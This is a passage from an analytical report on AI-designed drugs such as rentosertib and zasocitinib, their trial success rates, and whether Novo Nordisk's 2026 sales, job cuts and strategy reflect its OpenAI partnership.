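Nimbus and Schrödinger began working together in 2016, so an approval in March 2027 would come 10 or 11 years later, at the short end of the usual 10 to 15 years. Zasocitinib is better evidence that computers can help make a drug stronger than it is evidence that they can speed up development. A stronger drug would be worth more to Novo than a faster one, since Novo fell behind Lilly largely because patients lost more weight on Lilly's drug.

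### Rentosertib and its 71 patients

Rentosertib much more clearly deserves to be called an AI drug. Insilico Medicine, a Hong Kong-listed company, used one AI system to choose the target and another to design the molecule. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. Patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis, and existing drugs slow the disease without reversing it.

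The first system, PandaOmics, ranked possible targets using data from scarred tissue, maps of how proteins interact, and papers and patents. A protein called TNIK topped one of its lists. The second system, Chemistry42, then generated molecules that could block TNIK. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (2024) reports that it took about 18 months to get from the search for a target to a drug candidate. It also reports a Phase 1 trial in 78 healthy volunteers.

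The Phase 2a trial enrolled 71 patients at 22 hospitals and clinics in China and treated them for 12 weeks. It mainly tested safety, but the researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. They assigned 17 patients to a placebo and 18 to each of three doses: 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day, or 60 mg once a day. Patients could stay on their usual medicines, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* (2026).

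Patients on 60 mg once a day gained 98.4 mL on average, while those on the placebo lost 20.3 mL, according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025). The groups were so small that both figures are very uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a gain of 10.9 mL to a gain of 185.9 mL for the drug, and from a loss of 116.1 mL to a gain of 75.6 mL for the placebo. These figures imply a difference of about 119 mL, with an interval from slightly below zero to about 245 mL, so the drug may well work, but chance could still explain the result.

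Serious side effects were most common at the dose with the best result. Seven of the 18 patients on it had a serious adverse event, compared with three of the 17 on the placebo. That difference could also be due to chance, but liver problems and diarrhoea were the side effects that most often made patients stop treatment, so researchers will have to monitor patients' livers closely in the longer Phase 3 trial.

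Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that it had dosed the first patient in what it called the world's first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. Generate:Biomedicines, an American company, has a reasonable claim to have been earlier, because in December 2025 it started a Phase 3 trial of GB-0895, an asthma antibody it engineered with AI.

Insilico's trial will compare rentosertib with a placebo in 320 patients over 52 weeks, according to the company's July announcement (Insilico Medicine, 2026). *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* gives the company's timetable, which ends with approval in September 2030 (Proffitt, 2026). Insilico chose the drug's target at the end of 2019, so the whole programme would take almost 11 years if nothing goes wrong.

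Some of the speed comes from skipping trials rather than from AI. In China, Insilico skipped Phase 2b, the larger trial that normally determines the dose, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*. Generate:Biomedicines announced its Phase 3 trials after a Phase 1 trial in 96 people, and its chief executive stressed that the drug had got that far within four years. A company that skips a trial knows less about its drug when it starts Phase 3, the most expensive stage.

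### The drugs that failed

| Drug and company | Disease | Last stage | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| REC-994, Recursion | Malformed blood vessels in the brain | Phase 2 | Recursion dropped it in May 2025 |
| SGR-2921, Schrödinger | Blood cancer | Phase 1 | Two patients died from the treatment, and Schrödinger stopped in August 2025 |
| BEN-2293, BenevolentAI | Eczema | Phase 2a | It was safe but missed its goals for itch and inflammation in 2023 |
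| DSP-1181, Exscientia and Sumitomo | Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Phase 1 | The developers dropped it in January 2022 |
| VRG50635, Verge Genomics | ALS, a fatal nerve disease | Phase 1b | A marker of nerve damage rose when it should have fallen |

IntuitionLabs gives these details, and *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) also lists Verge's drug among the field's prominent setbacks.

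REC-994 is a reason for caution about rentosertib. In its Phase 2 trial, half the patients on the high dose had smaller lesions afterwards, compared with 28 percent of those on placebo. Santoro writes that Recursion discontinued the drug, its lead AI-discovered programme, because the sign of benefit did not last. The company gave up two other drugs at the same time. Rentosertib's result comes from 12 weeks of treatment, so nobody knows whether it will last either.

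DSP-1181 shows that faster early research doesn't always lead to a medicine. Its developers finished the exploratory research in less than 12 months, compared with an industry average of about four and a half years. In January 2020 it became the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials, but its developers dropped it two years later. Reaching a failure sooner does still free money and staff for the next drug.

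SGR-2921 is a reminder that good chemistry does not make a drug safe. It came from Schrödinger, whose software had helped design zasocitinib.

### Success rates in trials

The best-known study of success rates is a 2024 analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues for the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG). It covered about two dozen AI-discovered molecules that had reached trials. Santoro reports that 80 to 90 percent succeeded in Phase 1, compared with about half historically, and that about 40 percent succeeded in Phase 2.

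The Phase 1 result is probably not luck. If AI-derived drugs had the ordinary 52 percent chance of passing, 20 or more successes in 24 would happen about once in 700 tries. But some of the advantage could come from how companies choose and judge their drugs. Passing Phase 1 depends partly on a company's decision to continue, and a small company with a single drug has a strong incentive to do so. Many AI programmes also use targets that other researchers have already studied, whose risks are better known.

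The Phase 2 result is much weaker evidence. PitchBook, an investment data company, gives the same rates of 80 to 90 percent and 40 percent, but based on only 10 completed trials, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. The matching rates suggest that PitchBook relied on BCG's data, so its figures may not be independent. If all 10 were Phase 2 trials, 40 percent means four successes. Ten ordinary drugs, each with a 29 percent chance of success, would produce at least four successes about one time in three.

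The two accounts also disagree about the industry's usual Phase 2 success rate. Santoro treats it as 40 percent, which would mean AI has added nothing at that stage. PitchBook puts it at 29 percent, which would make AI-derived drugs more than a third more likely to pass. A fairer comparison would match each AI-derived drug with an ordinary one that treats the same disease and has an equally well-known target, but there are too few drugs for that.

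Insilico's own researchers noted in their paper on the rentosertib trial that AI-discovered drugs had failed in Phase 2 about as often as other drugs, AJMC reports.

### What better success rates would be worth

Suppose that, historically, 52 percent of drugs pass Phase 1, 29 percent of those pass Phase 2, 58 percent of those pass Phase 3, and regulators approve 91 percent of the drugs that pass all three. Multiplying the four rates gives a drug entering human trials an 8.0 percent chance of approval. That is within the 5 to 10 percent range that BCG uses, but below the Congressional Budget Office's estimate of about 12 percent. The table shows what happens to 1,000 drugs that enter human trials.

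| Assumption | Pass Phase 1 | Pass Phase 2 | Pass Phase 3 | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical rates | 520 | 151 | 87 | 80 |
| Phase 1 rises to 85%, later rates stay the same | 850 | 247 | 143 | 130 |
| Phase 1 rises to 85%, but the extra survivors all fail in Phase 2 | 850 | 151 | 87 | 80 |
| Phase 2 rises to 40% | 520 | 208 | 121 | 110 |
| Phase 1 rises to 85% and Phase 2 to 40% | 850 | 340 | 197 | 179 |

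Raising the Phase 1 rate to 85 percent increases the overall chance to 13.0 percent only if the additional drugs that pass are as likely to succeed in later trials as the others. AI could, however, make molecules that people tolerate well but that act on the wrong target. In that case, 330 more drugs would enter Phase 2 and all of them would fail. At Santoro's figure of $13 million for an average Phase 2 study, companies would spend about $4.3 billion more on these trials.

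Raising the Phase 2 success rate to 40 percent brings the overall success rate to 11.0 percent. This produces fewer approvals than the best case for Phase 1 but saves more on trials, because companies run 4.7 Phase 2 programmes for each approved drug instead of about 6.5 at the historical rates. A higher Phase 1 success rate doesn't reduce that number, because more drugs enter Phase 2 and the same share of them fail.

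If both rates rise, the overall chance is 17.9 percent, which matches the top of BCG's estimate of 9 to 18 percent for AI-discovered drugs. BCG assumed an ordinary rate for Phase 3 because it had no results from that phase.

All of this depends on historical rates, which vary by source. In the FDA's rough guide, quoted by AIAIAI.FYI, about 70 percent of drugs move on from Phase 1, 33 percent from Phase 2 and 25 to 30 percent from Phase 3. At those rates, raising Phase 1 to 85 percent or Phase 2 to 40 percent would each increase approvals by only about a fifth.

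### How much time AI saves

If a drug takes 12 years to develop, four of them in discovery, using AI to halve the discovery stage would save two years, or 17 percent of the total. Even if discovery took no time, development would still take eight years.

Insilico reports that it takes an average of 12 to 18 months to reach a drug candidate, compared with two and a half to four years for the traditional process. The midpoints of these ranges differ by two years. Santoro puts the traditional figure at four to six years, which would make the difference larger. Neither comparison is a controlled test, since Insilico chooses its own projects and some targets are much harder than others.

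Insilico makes and tests only 60 to 200 molecules in each programme. Novo's chemists didn't make many more than that to reach semaglutide, which was their 217th compound, but their project took seven years. The comparison is loose because semaglutide is a larger and quite different kind of molecule, but it suggests that AI's main benefit may be shortening the work between one compound and the next.

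Alex Zhavoronkov, Insilico's chief executive, told reporters that AI speeds up the work before a candidate is found, "but after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic." Rentosertib's timetable supports this. Finding the candidate took about a year and a half, and getting it from there to approval would take more than nine years. Insilico published the Phase 2a results in June 2025 and dosed its first Phase 3 patient 15 months later, a gap more than half as long as the two years it typically saves in discovery.

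Doustdar, Novo's chief executive, promised in April that the OpenAI partnership would help bring therapies to market "faster than ever before". Taken literally, that would mean beating two COVID-19 vaccines that needed only eight months of clinical development. Read more generously, it means that Novo's new drugs will arrive sooner than its earlier ones did. A saving of one or two years is plausible for drugs that start now, if Novo's chemists get as much from AI as Insilico reports. No AI-derived drug has yet shown such a saving, and the two furthest along would each take more than ten years to reach patients.

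Success rates could matter more for how long patients wait. A company that gets a drug to Phase 2 in five years has to start again or fall back on another candidate if the drug fails. Choosing a drug that works the first time would save far more than the two years in this example.

### Language models have less evidence behind them

The drugs above came mostly from specialised software, so a success for rentosertib would be weak evidence about general language models such as the ones Novo gets from OpenAI. BCG's study covers drugs that were in trials by 2024, so Novo can learn almost nothing from its success rates about what GPT-Rosalind can do.

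GPT-Rosalind is also too new to have produced results in patients. OpenAI released it in April 2026, less than eight months before December, and Insilico's fastest programme took nine months to reach a drug candidate. Even at that pace, a compound identified with GPT-Rosalind on the day of its release would still be in discovery in December. OpenAI's and Anthropic's general models have designed proteins that bound to their targets in the laboratory, but that step comes years before a trial result.

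The two kinds of software overlap. PandaOmics draws on papers and patents when it ranks targets, and a language model can read both. If using the two kinds of software together eventually leads to a good drug, it will be hard to tell how much each contributed.

### Where the bottleneck lies

Santoro makes the best case that AI has so far worked on the wrong part of the problem. He argues that designing a molecule depends on chemistry and physics, which have firm rules and a lot of data to learn from, while choosing a target requires knowing what causes a disease, which biologists understand only in fragments. A drug can fail because the molecule is poor or because the biological idea behind it is wrong, and he thinks AI has largely solved the first problem but barely addressed the second. He also points out that the savings come in the cheaper stages of development. A Phase 1 study costs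 about $4 million on average, while a Phase 3 trial costs $20 million and often far more.

BCG's figures support him, since the clearest gain is in Phase 1, which mostly tests whether people tolerate the molecule. PitchBook suggests that the gain "may reflect improved target selection", but Phase 1 is a poor test of that. A bad target can cause side effects, but a trial in healthy volunteers can't show whether blocking the target cures the disease.

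Zasocitinib had succeeded in Phase 3 by the end of 2025, so Santoro overstates when he writes that AI-designed drugs have no Phase 3 record yet. If zasocitinib counts as an AI drug, better molecular design has already produced a medicine that beat an approved competitor, even though its target was already known. Semaglutide and tirzepatide also show how valuable a better molecule can be when the biology is familiar.

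Zhavoronkov makes the strongest opposing case, arguing that rentosertib is "no longer only a speed story" because AI found a new target as well as a new molecule. If patients' lungs improve in Phase 3, that would be direct evidence that AI can do what Santoro thinks it can't. Zhavoronkov goes much further when he suggests that TNIK could matter in more than 60 conditions, including ageing, though he acknowledges that Insilico still has to do the experiments.

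BCG's researchers are hopeful about the later phases too. Jayanth, in *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, points to companies and universities using AI to understand what drives diseases and to check targets, which could raise success rates in Phases 2 and 3. That hope is reasonable, but the study has no Phase 3 results and too few Phase 2 results to show higher success rates. Dogum (2026), in *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*, is optimistic about AI's usefulness but "highly doubtful" that it will cure most diseases within ten years.

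Although Santoro and Zhavoronkov reach different conclusions, both think AI has sped up the search for molecules, and neither claims that it has sped up trials. Santoro would even put more money into AI for choosing targets, predicting which patients will respond and designing cheaper trials.

Recruitment may be the easiest of the slow steps to improve. Insilico expects to enrol 320 patients at about 50 sites between September 2026 and November 2028, or roughly one patient per site every four months. If AI searched medical records well enough to halve the recruitment time, rentosertib would reach patients about 13 months earlier. That is more than half the time Insilico typically saves in discovery. Novo could try the same approach with drugs it already has in trials.

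It will take longer to establish whether AI improves the choice of drugs. By July 2026 regulators had cleared 13 of Insilico's candidates for human trials. At historical rates, about one of the 13 would be expected to win approval, compared with two or three at the top of BCG's range. That difference is small enough that it could be due to chance, so even complete results from the field's best-known company would not settle the question.

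## Novo's sales, jobs and pipeline by December 2026

Novo did better in 2026 than it had forecast, but nothing suggests that OpenAI's tools were the reason. The growth came from the Wegovy pill, which Novo launched three months before the deal. By September, Novo had 13,000 fewer jobs than a year earlier. It had announced most of those cuts in 2025, saying they would free up money for research.

### The third-quarter results

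Novo's obesity sales rose 22 percent to DKK 26.1 billion in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Novo Nordisk Raises 2026 Outlook as Obesity Sales Climb 22%* (2026). This growth rate, like most of Novo's, excludes currency movements. Total sales rose only 4 percent, to DKK 79.2 billion, because sales of diabetes drugs, still the larger business, fell 5 percent.

The pill brought in DKK 5.4 billion, as much as in the whole first half of the year, according to B.T.'s *Wegovy-pillen har overpræsteret for Novo* (2026). Analysts had expected DKK 4.96 billion on average, according to Jensen's *Novo gets much-needed lift as Wegovy pill tops Wall Street forecasts* (2026). Sales of injectable Wegovy fell 2 percent, so without the pill Novo's obesity business would have shrunk slightly. The pill contributed somewhat less than its sales figure, since some of the people taking it would otherwise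 have bought the injection.

Novo's adjusted operating profit rose 27 percent to DKK 31.7 billion, mostly because restructuring had cost it about DKK 9 billion in the same quarter a year earlier, rather than because of greater efficiency. Morningstar's *Novo Nordisk Lifts Outlook as Rollout of Wegovy Weight-Loss Pill Continues* (2026) gives the increase in kroner as 34 percent, which puts the earlier profit at about DKK 23.7 billion. Without the restructuring costs, the earlier profit would have been about DKK 32.7 billion, and the latest figure would have been a fall of about 3 percent.

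The adjusted figure also leaves out DKK 8.7 billion of write-downs, which a company makes when it no longer expects an asset to earn back its recorded value. Novo wrote down DKK 4.6 billion on ziltivekimab, a heart drug that had failed in a large trial, and DKK 4.1 billion because of changes to its factories. With the write-downs included, operating profit fell 9 percent. Net profit fell 16 percent to DKK 16.7 billion, according to dpa-AFX's *Novo Nordisk Q3 Adj. Operating Profit Increases, Obesity Sales Up 22%* (2026).

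Novo raised its forecast for 2026 three times:

| Date of forecast | Expected change in adjusted sales and operating profit |
|---|---|
| 3 February | -13% to -5% |
| May | -4% at best |
| 4 August | -6% to 0% |
| 4 November | -2% to +2% |

The first increase came within weeks of the OpenAI deal, before the pilots could have had much effect. Novo attributed the November increase mainly to higher expected sales of its GLP-1 drugs. Its shares rose 4.5 percent on the news, but they had lost about two-thirds of their value since June 2024.

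### Novo and Lilly after April

Novo gained a clear lead over Lilly in weight-loss pills. In the week to 10 July, American doctors wrote about 153,000 prescriptions for the Wegovy pill and 24,000 for Lilly's Foundayo, which gave Novo 86.5 percent of the total. *GLP-1口服片剂市场* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reported these figures, which Citi's analysts took from IQVIA. Foundayo had been on sale for only 14 weeks, but the Wegovy pill had reached 113,000 prescriptions a week after the same time on sale.

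The prescription counts are inexact. Novo Nordisk's *Financial report for the period 1 January 2026 to 31 March 2026* (2026) gives more than 200,000 pill prescriptions for the week ending 17 April, about 14 weeks after the launch. That is nearly twice the IQVIA figure for the same point after launch, probably because Novo includes prescriptions from online pharmacies that IQVIA misses. Lilly also sells directly to patients, so complete data could move the shares in either direction, though hardly enough to put Foundayo ahead.

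虎嗅网 offers several explanations for Novo's lead, none of which involves AI. CVS preferred Wegovy to Lilly's drugs until the end of June. Doctors already knew the Wegovy name, while Lilly gave its pill a new name, Foundayo. Foundayo can also interfere with contraceptive pills and interacts with statins, a common kind of heart medicine. The Wegovy pill may be slightly more effective. Weight loss was 13.6 percent in its trial and 12 percent in Foundayo's, but these were separate trials.

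The lead may not grow much further. *The Oral GLP-1 Tracker* (Kansteiner, 2026) reports that Novo's pill was struggling to gain share by mid-August. By July, insurers covered Foundayo about as widely as Novo's pill.

Lilly remained well ahead in injections, a much larger business. In the first quarter of 2026, which ended two weeks before the OpenAI deal, Lilly had about 60 percent of the whole US market to Novo's 39. Those shares are a useful baseline for judging later changes. In November, Morningstar still described Lilly as taking share from Novo in injections.

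Lilly was also growing much faster than Novo. *Eli Lilly gegen Novo Nordisk* (2026), from the German stock-market site AktienCheck, reported that Lilly was growing by 39 percent and that three of its drugs outsold Novo's entire range. Lilly had raised its 2026 revenue forecast from $80 billion to $83 billion in February to as much as $92 billion. Novo had improved on its own forecasts but had not caught up with Lilly.

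*Obesity not a 'zero-sum game' as patients crave optionality, Novo CEO says* (Kansteiner, 2026) reported in August that Doustdar rejects the idea that only one company can win and expects patients to want a choice of drugs. His point is reasonable in a growing market, where Novo can sell more while losing share, but that was also true in the years when Novo lost its lead.

### Trial results since April

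The clearest result was that ziltivekimab missed its main goal in ZEUS, a Phase 3 trial, according to Indian Pharma Post's *Novo Nordisk lifts 2026 outlook as Wegovy pill drives global growth* (2026). The drug blocks interleukin-6, a molecule that promotes inflammation, and Novo hoped it would prevent heart attacks and strokes in people with both heart and kidney disease. In an earlier trial it had sharply reduced a marker of inflammation. The drug therefore seems to have worked as designed, and the likelier problem is that blocking interleukin-6 doesn't protect these patients' hearts. Santoro thinks AI has barely addressed this kind of failure.

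CagriSema disappointed investors again. Novo's shares fell in August even as it raised its forecast. Barclays blamed a CagriSema trial, "slightly soft" pill sales and investors' short-term positions, according to Euronext. *Lilly climbs, Novo falls as obesity drug battle intensifies* (Jensen, 2026) noted that Lilly's shares rose the same week because its injections had again sold better than analysts expected.

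European regulators approved the Wegovy pill in July. The approval was based on OASIS 4, a trial in which people lost up to 16.6 percent of their weight. That figure assumes everyone kept to the treatment, so it is higher than the 13.6 percent above. At a diabetes conference in September, Novo planned to present data on everyday use of the pill, on CagriSema's effect on appetite, and on zenagamtide, a newer drug based on amylin (Novo Nordisk's *Novo to share real-world and clinical data including Wegovy® pill* (2026)).

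### Why the deal cannot explain these results

All of the main products and trials behind Novo's 2026 results were well advanced when it signed with OpenAI:

| Drug | Stage reached before 14 April 2026 | Result afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Wegovy pill | On sale in the United States since 5 January 2026 | DKK 5.4 billion in third-quarter sales |
| Higher-dose Wegovy (7.2 mg) | Results from its main obesity trial in January 2025 | Novo began selling it more widely |
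| CagriSema | First large trial result in December 2024, US application in December 2025 | A trial disappointed investors in August 2026 |
| Ziltivekimab | Phase 3 trial under way since 2021 | The trial missed its main goal |

Novo's obesity sales grew by 22 percent in the first quarter, Novo Nordisk reported, the same rate as in the third. They had grown by 31 percent in 2025, according to Novo Nordisk's *Financial performance*, so growth did not speed up after the deal. OpenAI is not to blame for the failure of ziltivekimab, since Novo had chosen the target and designed the trial years before the deal.

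OpenAI's tools could still have helped a little with sales, for example by preparing material for the pill's launches outside the United States. Those markets brought in DKK 1.22 billion in the third quarter, according to Morningstar. But launching the pill in new countries would have added sales without AI, and Novo has not credited AI with any of those sales.

### The strategy day of 21 September

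Doustdar presented Novo's plans to investors in London on 21 September, at the company's first such event since March 2024. Novo Nordisk's *Highlights to be presented at Novo’s Capital Markets Day 2026* (2026) sets out these goals:

| Goal | Date |
|---|---|
| Launch more than five drugs that each sell for several billion dollars a year | 2030 |
| Start or complete at least five Phase 3 programmes in obesity and diabetes, and five in other diseases | 2030 |
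| Increase revenue as fast as the industry average | 2026 to 2030 |
| Treat more than 60 million patients | 2030 |
| Be able to supply obesity pills to ten times as many people | 2030 |
| Sell more than DKK 150 billion a year of drugs now in development | 2035 |

The last goal equals about half of Novo's current yearly sales. Novo has adjusted it for risk, which normally means multiplying each drug's expected sales by its chance of reaching the market. The goal includes the drugs Novo already has in development and will have to depend mainly on them, since a drug begun in 2026 would probably arrive too late. AI could help Novo reach the 2035 goal by shortening trials or improving their design, but probably not by discovering new drugs.

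AI does not appear among the highlights Novo published for the day, although speakers may have discussed it. This is a little surprising, because Novo had announced its collaboration with Anthropic five days earlier. Doustdar said in that announcement that AI could "increase productivity in R&D and compress the path from research to marketed product". He gave no figure for either, and the published goals for 2030 and 2035 don't include one.

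Novo's shares fell 7.7 percent that Monday and 10.4 percent by Wednesday's close, according to B.T.'s *Novo-aktien fortsætter nedtur efter opdateret strategi* (2026). Investors wanted more concrete goals and worried about growth in the weight-loss business. Brune pointed out in *Nach dem Kapitalmarkttag* (2026) that the goals were also lower than analysts had expected. The fall took the shares to their lowest level since April, the month of the OpenAI deal. Investors already knew about both AI partnerships, so they evidently did not think the partnerships made up for Novo's weaker prospects.

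Doustdar acknowledged that Novo had to win back investors' trust by delivering better results. He called the business a marathon and said Novo should not abandon the right strategy because of its share price.

### The job cuts

Novo announced in September 2025 that it would cut about 9,000 jobs (roughly 12 percent of its workforce), including 5,000 in Denmark. A year later Doustdar told investors that the company had cut 13,000 full-time posts, according to B.T.'s *Novo har skåret 13.000 stillinger siden melding om fyringsrunde* (2026), but he did not specify how many were in Denmark. Citing the business newspaper *Børsen*, B.T. reported that Novo's Danish workforce fell from 33,820 in September 2025 to 26,511 in late July 2026, a drop of more than a fifth.

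Novo has given much the same explanation for the cuts throughout. Novo Nordisk's *Financial report for the period 1 January 2025 to 30 September 2025* (2025) describes the aim as "streamlining Novo Nordisk's operations to reinvest for growth". Doustdar said in London that the savings would pay for research and development and make the company more competitive. The Irish Times' *Novo cuts 13,000 jobs in a year* (2026) described the cuts as part of Novo's effort to lower costs.

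Novo's spending partly supports the explanation that the savings helped pay for research. In late 2025 it agreed to buy Akero Therapeutics, which was developing a drug for fatty liver disease, for $5.2 billion. But it also ended several stem cell projects, including a search for a cure for type 1 diabetes, according to Close Concerns.

No source attributes any of the cuts to OpenAI's tools, and the dates make a large role unlikely:

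| Date | Novo's employees |
|---|---|
| September 2025, when Novo announced the cuts | about 78,400 |
| April 2026, when it signed with OpenAI | about 68,800 |
| September 2026 | about 66,000 |

More than three-quarters of the reduction came before Novo announced the deal. The remaining employees, just under 3,000, probably left under the 2025 plan, since large layoffs take months, especially in countries with long notice periods. Some of their posts may instead have been cut because AI made them unnecessary.

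AI in general is harder to rule out than the OpenAI deal, because Novo was using language models before 2025. The best example is NovoScribe. MongoDB's figures imply that with it, Novo needs 39 fewer full-time staff to write trial reports. They may have moved to other work, and even if all 39 had left, they would account for 0.3 percent of the 13,000 posts.

Doustdar told Reuters in April that he expected hiring to slow, which can reduce a workforce without dismissals. Suppose 7 percent of Novo's 66,000 employees, or about 4,600 people, leave in a normal year. If Novo replaced only three out of four, it would have about 1,150 fewer employees after a year. This would affect job seekers, such as new graduates, more than current staff. Layoff announcements would not include this reduction, so the number of people Novo recruits each year is a better figure to watch.

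### When an effect could appear

Novo will publish its results for 2026 on 3 February 2027. These will be the first after its deadline for "full integration", but will mostly cover the months before it. The first useful comparison of costs will come with the results for the first half of 2027, which Novo would normally publish that August.

| Area | Earliest date for an effect | Figure that would show it | Figure to compare it with |
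|---|---|---|---|
| Office costs | August 2027 | Administrative costs as a share of sales | The same share in the first half of 2026 |
| Trial paperwork | Second half of 2027 | Time from a trial's results to an application | Nine months from REDEFINE 2 to the CagriSema application |
| Factories | During 2027 | Share of batches that fail, and pills made per production line | The same figures before the pilots |
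| Early research | Second half of 2027 | Time from choosing a target to a drug candidate | Novo's average before June 2026 |
| Choice of targets | About 2035 | Share of drugs that succeed in Phase 2 | About 29 percent in the industry |

The research dates assume that Novo finds drug candidates as fast as Insilico, in 12 to 18 months. A project Novo's scientists began with GPT-Rosalind in June 2026 could produce a candidate between June and December 2027. Animal tests and the first two phases of trials would take another eight or nine years at the usual pace.

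The partnership could affect sales much sooner through manufacturing. B.T. reported that Novo can apparently sell every Wegovy pill it makes, so if a model helped engineers fix a fault that was holding up production, the extra pills would quickly add revenue. But Novo is also expanding its capacity, which would raise sales too, so output per production line is a better measure of the partnership's effect than total sales.

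It will also be hard to tell whether the software reduces costs, because removing 13,000 posts will lower administrative costs in 2027 whether or not the software works. Novo could separate the two effects by comparing departments that got OpenAI's tools early with similar departments that were still waiting for them. The pilots offered a chance to do this, but that chance will end once every department has the tools, which Novo plans to achieve by the end of December.
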